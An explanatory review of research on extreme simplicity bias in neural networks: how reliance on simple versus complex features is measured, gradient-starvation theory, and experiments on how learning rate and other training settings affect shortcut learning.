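# How training choices change extreme simplicity bias in neural networks

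## What extreme simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest rule when several patterns in the training data would each give the right answer. Researchers have often considered it beneficial because simple rules tend to work on new data. In its extreme form, the network relies exclusively on the simplest predictive pattern, and scrambling all the more complex ones leaves its output unchanged. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) documented this extreme form and illustrated the danger with a classifier that tells white swans from bears. Colour alone is enough to classify most pictures correctly, but it fails on polar bears, which a classifier that used shape would get right.

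The open question is how much the outcome depends on the training regime, meaning the choice of optimizer, step size, batch size, stopping rule, initialization (the starting weights) and data processing.

### How gradient descent trains a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a label. It uses its weights, often millions of numbers, to compute a raw score called the logit, which can then be converted into a probability. With two classes, coded +1 and −1, a positive logit means class +1 and a negative logit means class −1. A logit far from zero means the prediction is confident.

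Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that grows as the predictions on labelled examples get worse. One standard choice, which appears in Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yz)), where y is the true label and z the logit. A logit of size 4 costs about 0.018 if its sign is right and about 4.018 if it is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and steepness of the change in loss, and gradient descent moves each weight a short way downhill. Working through all the data for every move would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time:

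new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD is the simplest optimizer. Adam, the most common alternative, rescales each weight's step based on the recent size of that weight's gradients. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

Shah and colleagues trained on their synthetic data with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, which makes roughly 195 steps per epoch with 50,000 examples. They trained for at most 500 epochs and stopped early once the training loss fell below 0.01. Because of this stopping rule, a network that reaches that loss using only the simplest feature gets no further training in which it could learn a harder one.

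The decision boundary is the surface on which the logit is zero, and the margin is the shortest distance from any data point to that surface. When the margin is small, a small change to the input can flip the prediction. Relying on only one feature makes the margin smaller than it could be. On the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, a classifier that averaged the predictions from all d predictive coordinates would have a margin that grows with √d, while a network that relies on one coordinate gets no extra margin from the others.

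### Simple and complex features

Suppose each example consists of two numbers. The first is a linear coordinate, on which class +1 lies between 0.1 and 1 and class −1 lies between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. The second is a slab coordinate, on which the classes alternate in bands. With three bands, class −1 occupies the middle and class +1 occupies both ends, so separating them takes two cuts. Five bands take four cuts, and seven take six.

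Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that reaches the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. This number is one for the linear coordinate and k − 1 for a slab with k bands. A simple feature is a property of the input that predicts the label through an easy rule, such as a single threshold, while a complex feature predicts it only through a harder rule. A simple feature that no longer predicts the label outside the training data is called a shortcut or, in much of the literature, a spurious feature. Many papers call the complex feature the core feature.

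Researchers can count the linear pieces in the boundary because they built the data. For photographs, nobody knows how many pieces the boundary for "truck" needs, or even where one feature ends and the next begins. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's dependence on semi-synthetic images to this lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) instead measures a feature's complexity by the computation that gradient-based training needs to learn it. This definition applies to more kinds of data, but it is nearly circular, because if "simple" means quick to learn by gradient descent, it is unsurprising that gradient descent learns simple features first. Counting linear pieces avoids this problem because it can be done before training.

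### The test data

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of data. In the main slab data of Shah and colleagues, each example has 50 coordinates, of which one is linear and 49 have five bands. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates so that no single input number corresponds to a feature.

Their image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, applies the same idea to images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero sits above an automobile, and in the other a one sits above a truck. Later papers often call images of this type "Dominoes". The digit is the simple feature and the vehicle is the complex one. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reaches 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone, so the complex feature is almost enough to tell the classes apart in practice.

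Waterbirds and CelebA use more realistic images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and 95% of each type appear in training against the matching background, water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label is blond or dark hair and the correlated attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

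Papers usually treat the background and the gender as the simple features, but the evidence that the background is simpler is weak for Waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to classify the background instead, with the bird as the shortcut. When bird and background matched in every training image, accuracy on the hardest combination of the two was 36.1%, compared with 38.4% in the usual direction. The networks relied on the bird about as heavily as on the background, though pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, may have made objects easier for them to recognise. Waterbirds is therefore poorly suited to testing whether networks pick the simpler of two features, although it is a good test of reliance on a shortcut.

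The data sets also differ in whether the two features ever predict different labels during training. In fully redundant data, such as the slab data just described and the original MNIST-CIFAR, the simple and the complex feature each predict every label correctly. Waterbirds and CelebA include contradicting examples (also called bias-conflicting or minority examples), on which the simple feature predicts the wrong label. In fully redundant data, a network that follows the simple feature makes no training errors, and the labels don't favour either feature. If a network trained on such data uses the complex feature at all, the cause must be the architecture or the training regime. Contradicting examples also push a network towards the complex feature, because the loss has a larger gradient on examples the network gets wrong. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the logit is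 about 55 times as large for a wrong logit of size 4 as for a right one of the same size.

Qiu and colleagues set this with a parameter, the probability that the two features agree, which ranges from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1 (fully redundant). Data sets with the same name can differ in this setting. Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR with no contradicting examples, while Vasudeva and colleagues used 5%. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, extended the images to ten classes and used 10%. Two papers can therefore report opposite results on "MNIST-CIFAR" and both be correct.

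### Measuring reliance

A network's reliance on a feature is how much its predictions change when that feature is scrambled or reversed. Shah and colleagues scramble a feature by replacing its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole data set. They leave the rest of the input unchanged and score the trained network again. With two equally common classes, a randomized accuracy (the accuracy after shuffling) of 50% is chance level and means that the network depended on the shuffled feature. They also report randomized AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve after shuffling, which reflects how well the logits rank one class above the other. It is 0.5 at chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

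Accuracy and AUC can both stay the same after shuffling even when a network uses the complex feature. Suppose the logit is 3s + c, where s and c are each +1 or −1, depending on which class the simple and complex features indicate. On ordinary examples the two features agree, so the logit is 4 or −4. Shuffling c shrinks about half of these logits to 2 or −2, but no sign changes, and every example of class +1 still ranks above every example of class −1. Accuracy stays at 100% and AUC at 1.0, as they would if the logit didn't depend on c. Accuracy alone can therefore show only that the simple feature outweighs the complex one. For a network to count as invariant to the complex features, Shah and colleagues also require the distribution of logits to stay essentially identical when those features are shuffled.

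A harsher test makes the simple feature point to the wrong class every time. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network on images of digits with a coloured patch in the corner, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2, then swapped the colours for the test. An accuracy near zero means that the network follows the patch, and an accuracy near 100% means that it follows the digit. With ten classes, a network can also give an answer that matches neither feature, so Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, measure how often it follows each one. In their training data, the position of a bright pixel encodes which handwritten digit the image shows. At test time, every image carries the pixel of a neighbouring digit, and they count how often the network names the digit shown and how often it names the one the pixel encodes. Reversal tests show which feature determines the answer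 when the two disagree, but not whether the other feature had any influence. For example, if s is the simple feature and c the complex one, a network that computes 3s + c scores 0%, and so does one that ignores c.

Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure on Waterbirds and CelebA. Each combination of label and simple feature forms a group, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It can be far below the average. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

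Low worst-group accuracy can have more than one cause. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, even in the worst group, so they had fitted the exceptions but failed on new ones. A network that combines a shortcut with a few dozen memorized pictures might behave this way. A training setting that raises worst-group accuracy may therefore have reduced reliance on the shortcut, or it may have helped the network generalize from very few contradicting examples.

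Barsbey and colleagues instead report "unbiased" accuracy on most of their other data, which is the accuracy on test images where the simple feature is independent of the label. It works much like randomized accuracy. If the classes are balanced, a network that uses only the simple feature scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten.

### Measuring encoding

A network can compute a feature without using it in its predictions. Suppose the last hidden layer of the invented network has two units, one holding the simple feature s and the other the complex feature c, and the final layer sets the logit to 4s + 0c. The hidden layer contains c in full, but the predictions don't depend on it. Encoding is how well a feature can be read from the internal representation, whether or not the predictions depend on it.

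The standard measure is decoded accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze a network's feature extractor and replace its final linear layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on held-out data balanced so that the simple feature no longer predicts the label. In the invented network, the new layer would shift its weight to c and score 100%. Real networks can come close to this. Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the complex feature from some networks whose worst-group accuracy was zero. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sources of failure: a poor representation of the complex feature, and a final layer that gives a good representation too little weight. Comparing the scores before and after retraining separates the two.

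Blanking out the simple half of the image can give a misleading picture of what the network has learned, because the black rectangle can itself affect the prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may simply treat an empty top half as a 1.

Decoded accuracy needs a careful baseline because it can be well above chance even for a feature the network had no reason to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, then refitted the final layer to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 61.4% when the bottom half was a vehicle and 92.5% when it was another digit. A decoded accuracy of 60% on MNIST-CIFAR therefore does not show that the network learned about vehicles. Decoded accuracy can also understate what a network learned. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features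 for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard an attribute on the way to the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers.

High decodability also does not show that a model uses a feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A small classifier fitted to one model's internal representation still recovered tense with 83% accuracy, the same as for a model trained on mixed tenses. *The Objective Decides* (2026) compares twelve models of physical dynamics, all of which encoded a conserved quantity. Outside the training distribution, accuracy was 0.14 for the models that relied on a shortcut and 1.00 for those that used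 the conserved quantity. Poor decodability does not prove that a model ignores a feature, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain internal states changed the answer even though classifiers could recover little about the count from them.

The table applies the measures to four versions of the invented network, all of them perfect on fully redundant training data.

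| Hidden layer holds | Logit | Accuracy, simple feature shuffled | Accuracy, complex feature shuffled | Accuracy, simple feature reversed | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4s | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| s and c | 4s | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| s and c | 3s + c | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| s and c | s + 3c | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A claim that a training choice "helps" can refer to any of three changes in this table. If c enters the hidden layer while the logit stays at 4s, the complex feature is better encoded but no prediction changes. If the logit moves from 4s to 3s + c, the bias is weakened because the complex feature has some influence, but the simple feature still decides every case. The bias is removed only when the logit reaches s + 3c, in the sense that predictions stay correct when the simple feature indicates the wrong class.

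### Three views of the cause

The first view is that the bias comes from gradient training itself, and it rests largely on the 2020 experiments of Shah and colleagues. The second is that the bias comes from particular training settings, such as the small learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues compare with large ones. The third is that the data determine which settings help. Dragutinović and colleagues argue this for optimizers, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the feature a network learns changes with the amount of training data.

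These views make different predictions. If the first is right, changing ordinary settings on fully redundant data should not change reliance, even if it changes encoding. If the second is right, a good setting should reduce reliance across data sets. If the third is right, the same setting should help on some data sets and hurt on others, depending on something measurable, such as the strength of the simple feature or the share of contradicting examples.

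## The view that gradient training itself produces the bias

The first view is that a network that follows the gradient from random weights will settle on the simplest sufficient feature, whatever its optimizer, step size or regularization. Shah and colleagues provided the original evidence in 2020 with a theorem and a long series of experiments. Earlier and later work has proposed a mechanism.

### A theorem about the first steps

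The theorem concerns a simplified version of the slab data. The linear coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab coordinate is 0 for class −1 and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for class +1. The remaining coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), where y is the label and z is the logit. It falls linearly as yz increases and is zero once yz reaches 1.

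All weights start close to zero. On the linear coordinate, examples of both classes push a hidden unit's weight in the same direction, so it grows by a steady η/(2√k) per step in a network with k hidden units. On the slab coordinate, the class +1 examples at +1 and those at −1 push the weight in opposite directions, and their effects nearly cancel. What remains is proportional to the weight, which is tiny. After about 4/η steps, the linear weight has reached roughly 2/√k, while the slab weight has barely moved and is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. By then the network makes almost no errors on new data.

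The proof holds only while every example still has a positive loss, so it covers only early training. Under the hinge loss, the network would change little after that anyway, because yz is by then close to 1 for every example, where the gradient vanishes. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and the theorem does not establish what a network does when training continues under that loss. The theorem also assumes a fresh batch of data at every step and fixed output weights.

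### The settings tested in 2020

The experiments covered most of the choices a practitioner would ordinarily make. The table gives the randomized AUC after Shah and colleagues shuffled the simplest feature. When they shuffled the complex features instead, the randomized AUC stayed at about 1.0.

| What varied | Values tried | AUC, simplest feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, synthetic data | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, one or two layers deep | 0.49–0.51 |
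| Architecture, MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121, on three choices of digits and vehicles | 0.50–0.54 |
| Optimizer and activation function | SGD, Adam and RMSProp, each with ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU and tanh | 0.50 |
| Regularization | Dropout of 0, 5 and 10%, with two strengths of weight decay | 0.50 |
| Initialization | Two standard schemes, with the weights scaled by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 | 0.49–0.51 |
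| Size of the problem | 2 to 10 input coordinates, 1 to 6 of them slabs | 0.50–0.51 |

An AUC near 0.50 in this test is stronger evidence than an accuracy of 50%. In the invented network whose logit is 3s + c, shuffling s would cut accuracy to 50% but AUC only to about 0.8, because c would still rank many of the examples correctly. AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 allow almost no such contribution, though the image networks' AUCs of up to 0.54 allow a slight one.

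A lack of capacity or data doesn't explain the result. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. When the data had one linear coordinate and 249 slabs, a network 2,000 units wide still relied on the linear coordinate and ignored the slabs. The simplest feature didn't have to be linear. When it was a five-band slab, the networks used it and ignored the seven-band slabs.

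Ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks, show how strongly simplicity affects which features networks use. On data containing only five-band slabs, different networks relied on different slabs, and averaging ten networks raised test accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On data with a noisy linear coordinate and many noiseless seven-band slabs, every network relied on the linear coordinate. They all made the same mistakes, so averaging them left accuracy at 75%.

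Adversarial training was a harder test because it can make the complex features necessary. It changes each training input slightly, in whatever way most harms the prediction, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Shah and colleagues built data from ten five-band slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten seven-band slabs with wide gaps. A classifier that uses only the five-band slabs can withstand changes up to size 0.30, and one that uses all twenty slabs can withstand about 0.62. For changes up to 0.25, a wide network learned to withstand them by combining several five-band slabs, and it still ignored the others. From 0.30 upwards, where success required the seven-band slabs, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 50%. The results up to 0.25 directly support the view that gradient training produces the bias. The collapse is harder to interpret, because when a network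 fails to train at all, we can't tell which features training would favor.

Shah and colleagues found a partial exception. They first trained a network on slabs alone until it classified perfectly, then replaced a slab that it wasn't using with a linear coordinate and continued training. The network came to use the linear coordinate but still relied partly on the slabs. They repeated this starting from blends of the slab network's weights and random weights. When at least half of the blend was random, the final network used only the linear coordinate. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always abandon a complex feature that the network already uses, which limits the view to training from weights that are random or close to random.

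In these experiments, Shah and colleagues also used no data augmentation (random alterations of the training inputs) and stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, so they did not test longer training. Their finding that the choice of optimizer made no difference does not hold for all data, since Dragutinović and colleagues and others later found differences between SGD and Adam.

### A less accurate feature can still win

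Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that predicted the label less accurately than the more complex ones. They placed 10% of the examples in a band around zero on the linear coordinate, where its sign gives no information about the label, so the best linear rule was right 95% of the time. Each of the 49 seven-band slab features still predicted every label correctly.

They trained six fully connected networks of different sizes and searched 180 combinations of SGD settings for each. These combined five learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, four batch sizes from 4 to 256, three strengths of weight decay and three values of momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. A run could last up to 10 million updates. (The best setting listed for one network has a learning rate of 1.0, which is outside the stated range.)

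For each network, the search kept the combination of settings with the best accuracy on held-out data. Test accuracy was still only 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the linear coordinate cut it to 50%. Any combination that let a network learn a slab properly would have scored higher and been selected, so the search evidently contained none.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the linear rule can achieve. The networks had memorized many of the exceptions to that rule, although any one slab would have classified all of them correctly. Networks could learn the slabs, since one combination of settings from the same search gave close to 100% test accuracy when slabs were the only features.

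This result is the hardest to explain for anyone who attributes the bias to particular settings, but the amount of data could also explain it. When the slabs are the only features, all 40,000 examples push the network towards them. With the linear coordinate present, most of the push comes from the 4,000 or so examples in the uninformative band. The comparison doesn't establish that 4,000 examples are enough to learn a seven-band slab. Shah and colleagues cautioned that the failed search does not mean that SGD and its variants can never mitigate the bias.

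### Gradient starvation

A network ignores a complex feature completely only if it learns the simple feature first and doing so removes the training signal for learning anything else. It learns the simple feature first partly because of the near-cancellation on the slab coordinate. The training signal then disappears because of the shape of the loss function.

Under the logistic loss, the gradient from each example carries a weight of

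1 / (1 + exp(yz)) = 1 − exp(−loss)

At the start of training, the logit z is near zero and the weight on each example's gradient is 0.5. An example with a loss of 0.01 has a logit of about 4.6 on the correct side and a weight of about 0.01. When the average loss reaches 0.01, where Shah and colleagues stopped training, the average weight is about fifty times smaller than at the start. Fully redundant data has no contradicting examples to keep the gradient large.

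Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example contains a common feature and only some also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the label. In the equation for the rare feature's growth, the strength of the common feature appears inside an exponential in the denominator, so the rare feature grows more slowly as the network learns the common one.

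The resulting bound can be stated in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. If the rare feature occurs in a tenth of the class, the network's log-odds when it sees only that feature are at most a tenth of its log-odds when it sees only the common feature. A network that is 99.99% confident about the common feature is then at most 72% confident about the rare one. The proof assumes very small training steps and hidden units that respond to only one class from the start. The bound applies at the moment when the network's confidence reaches a chosen level. If training continues to a higher level, the bound on the rare feature rises slowly.

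In this theorem the favoured feature leads because it is more frequent. If both features occurred in every example, the bound would not distinguish them. Starvation can therefore widen a lead and make it last, but something else has to create the lead. In the slab data, the difference in complexity creates it.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network correctly classified 100% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They concluded that the network had not learned the animals' features. The experiment shows only that the network didn't rely on those features, because it didn't measure whether the network encoded them.

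Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens at the end of training for two coupled features of unequal strength, when the loss is cross-entropy (the standard classification loss) with weight decay. The proof's main restriction is that it assumes the "lazy" or neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its internal features hardly change during training, so it can only reweight the features it starts with.

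Their small demonstration used two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary. When a small shift opened a gap between them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, Adam, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network) and a change of architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

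Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay, which penalizes large weights, with a penalty on the squared logits, a method they call spectral decoupling. This stops a network from lowering its loss indefinitely by growing more confident about a feature it already uses, so the gradient stays large enough for it to learn other features. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in testing, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colour, because when given only a misleading colour and no digit, it was wrong as often as the standard network, though far less confident.

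These gains are evidence for the mechanism, because the method was designed to keep the gradient from fading. They are weaker evidence that the method is a practical remedy, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test conditions for the coloured digits and on worst-group performance for CelebA, and both data sets include contradicting examples. The gains also narrow the first view. If a different penalty can get the network to use the digit's shape, gradient descent causes the bias only in combination with an ordinary loss function.

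### Later theorems

Starvation slows the learning of the complex feature but doesn't stop it, so a network might still learn it fully given unlimited time. Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 that one kind of network would not. It has one hidden layer of unlimited width and is trained with the logistic loss and infinitely small steps in the "rich" regime, where internal features change during training. In the data, one input coordinate, the linear one, separates the classes with a single threshold. Any number of other coordinates may also separate them, but only with a more complicated rule, and all coordinates are independent given the label. If training converges, the final network depends only on the linear coordinate.

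The proof builds on a 2020 theorem by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach that such training, if it converges, ends at the network with the largest margin. Here "margin" means the smallest value of yz on the data for a fixed overall size of the weights, not the distance between the data and the decision boundary. A single threshold gives a large logit with little weight, whereas a slab needs several hidden units working against each other. The network with the largest margin in this sense can therefore have a decision boundary very close to the data.

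The theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the first view, because in its setting no amount of further training would make the network use the complex feature. Its conditions are narrow, though. Each class must lie at least 1 from the threshold on the linear coordinate, which is a wide gap given that on every other coordinate one class occurs at 0 and the other at both −1 and +1. In the main slab data of Shah and colleagues, that distance is only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the theorem does not cover them. Morwani and colleagues also assume convergence instead of proving it, and they restrict the result to one hidden layer because nobody has an equally clear account of where training ends in deeper networks. A second theorem extends the conclusion to the lazy regime, but only for predicted labels, not logits, and on a much more specialized data set.

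To test the idea on photographs, they froze a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained a small network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 numbers it computes from each picture. They then looked for a few directions in this space that determined the prediction. On Waterbirds, three directions were enough. When they kept a picture's values along those three and replaced the rest with another picture's, accuracy only fell from 91.9% to 91.5%. But the logits changed by about 25%, and by 29% to 39% on the other data sets. The prediction therefore depended mostly on a few directions but not exclusively, as extreme simplicity bias would require. A single direction may also combine the background with the bird, so a network that relies on a few directions isn't necessarily relying on a simple feature of the picture.

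More recent theory follows training step by step. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved that a network's output early in training separates the examples that contain a shortcut from those that don't. Their analysis uses squared-error loss and approximates the network with a linear one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed both simplifications by training both layers of a ReLU network with SGD and the logistic loss.

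In their data, every input is +1 or −1. The complex feature is the XOR of the first two inputs, so the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, and neither input alone carries any information about the label. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

Training passes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially in the second phase. The weights that could compute XOR also grow exponentially, but they start smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is the shortcut. Starvation occurs in the third phase, which takes up most of the training time. The network is now confident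 on the examples that the shortcut fits, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially with that confidence.

After about log(d)/η steps, accuracy is close to 100% on the examples that the shortcut fits and close to 0% on the examples that contradict it. Without the shortcut, a comparable amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR. The theorem doesn't cover training beyond this point. It also requires λ to be far smaller than 1/log(d), so contradicting examples become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows.

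When λ stays fixed, the contradicting examples eventually push back. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified model with a single hidden unit. In that model the shortcut weight levels off, and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

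2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. This rate is about 0.40 when a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, 0.09 when one in a hundred does and 0.014 when one in a thousand does. It goes to zero as the data become fully redundant.

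## The view that training settings produce the bias: the evidence from learning rate

In the single-unit model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, doubling the learning rate η halves the number of steps and changes nothing else. Their theorem covers only small learning rates, far below 1/log³(d) for data with d inputs. According to the second view, larger rates change which solution training reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there. Barsbey and colleagues made the strongest case for this in 2025.

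### Accuracy at small and large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on synthetic, semi-synthetic and natural image data, always including some examples that contradict the shortcut. In their parity data, each input holds two strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the longer string contains an odd number of 1s. The shorter string gives the same answer in 90% of training examples. In the moon-star data, the label is the shape and the shortcut is where it appears in the image. Colored MNIST pairs each digit with a colour, Double MNIST pairs it with a second, brighter digit, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each kind of object with a kind of image damage. Contradicting examples made up 2.5% of Colored MNIST and Double MNIST and 10% of most of the other datasets.

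They kept the learning rate constant, added no penalty on the weights, and stopped when the network classified every training example correctly, so every network had somehow fitted the contradicting examples too. They raised the rate until training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25%. The exception was a Swin Transformer, an image network already pretrained on ImageNet, which they then trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

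Their graphs rescale each accuracy curve to the same height, which hides the size of the effect. The table instead gives the lowest and highest actual accuracies in each range of learning rates, taken from their supplement. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, so the lowest accuracies come mostly from small rates, but the lowest and highest don't necessarily occur at the two ends of the range.

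| Data | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Moon-star | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
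| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

These differences vary widely in size. On Double MNIST, changing only the learning rate moved a ResNet-50 from 42% to almost 96%. The gain on CelebA is about 7 points. For the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, the difference is only 0.1 points, even though Barsbey and colleagues had raised the share of contradicting examples to 25% for that network. Taking the highest and lowest of several noisy results guarantees some gap, so the small differences mean little.

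The larger networks had more room to improve mainly because their lowest accuracies were lower. On Colored MNIST, the lowest accuracy was 72.7% for the fully connected network and 55.7% for ResNet-50. Comparing architectures at one small learning rate could therefore lead researchers to blame size for a problem that depends partly on the rate.

None of the ten-class results shows extreme simplicity bias. Even the worst ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR scored 26.2%, well above the 10% that the shortcut alone would give. The best scored 47.5%, still far short of learning the photographs properly. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, got about 83% from a similar network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, without augmentation and with a small learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues' results show that the learning rate can shift the balance between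 two features when the network already uses both to some extent. Only the parity data, where the lowest accuracy was 55.3% against a chance level of 50%, come near the extreme case.

Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Adam, when they cut the learning rate tenfold after 1,000 steps, and when they trained until the loss was below 0.00001. The last check addresses the possibility that a small rate only needed more time. In another experiment, they started a ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different points. About 1,000 steps at the higher rate, or roughly two epochs, gave the network nearly all of the benefit.

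They also studied CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without adding a shortcut. Using an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's prediction, they found that networks trained at higher learning rates gave less weight to the background. This suggests the effect extends to ordinary photographs, but attribution maps are weaker evidence than scrambling the background and measuring the change in predictions.

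### Other settings that give similar gains

If the learning rate has a special role, other settings should have less effect. Barsbey and colleagues varied six of these when training a ResNet-18. Focal loss reduces the loss on examples the network already classifies confidently, so harder examples count for more. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM) looks for weights that can change slightly without increasing the loss much. The table gives the highest accuracy each setting reached. The lowest accuracies were similar across settings, at 68–73% on Colored MNIST, 85–88% on Double MNIST and 24–26% on MNIST-CIFAR.

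| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

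High learning rates have hardly any advantage in accuracy alone. The L2 penalty and smaller batches both did slightly better on Double MNIST, and only focal loss and ASAM did clearly worse on MNIST-CIFAR. Barsbey and colleagues make the narrower claim that high learning rates most consistently produce networks that have this accuracy and remain accurate after pruning, which removes some of their units.

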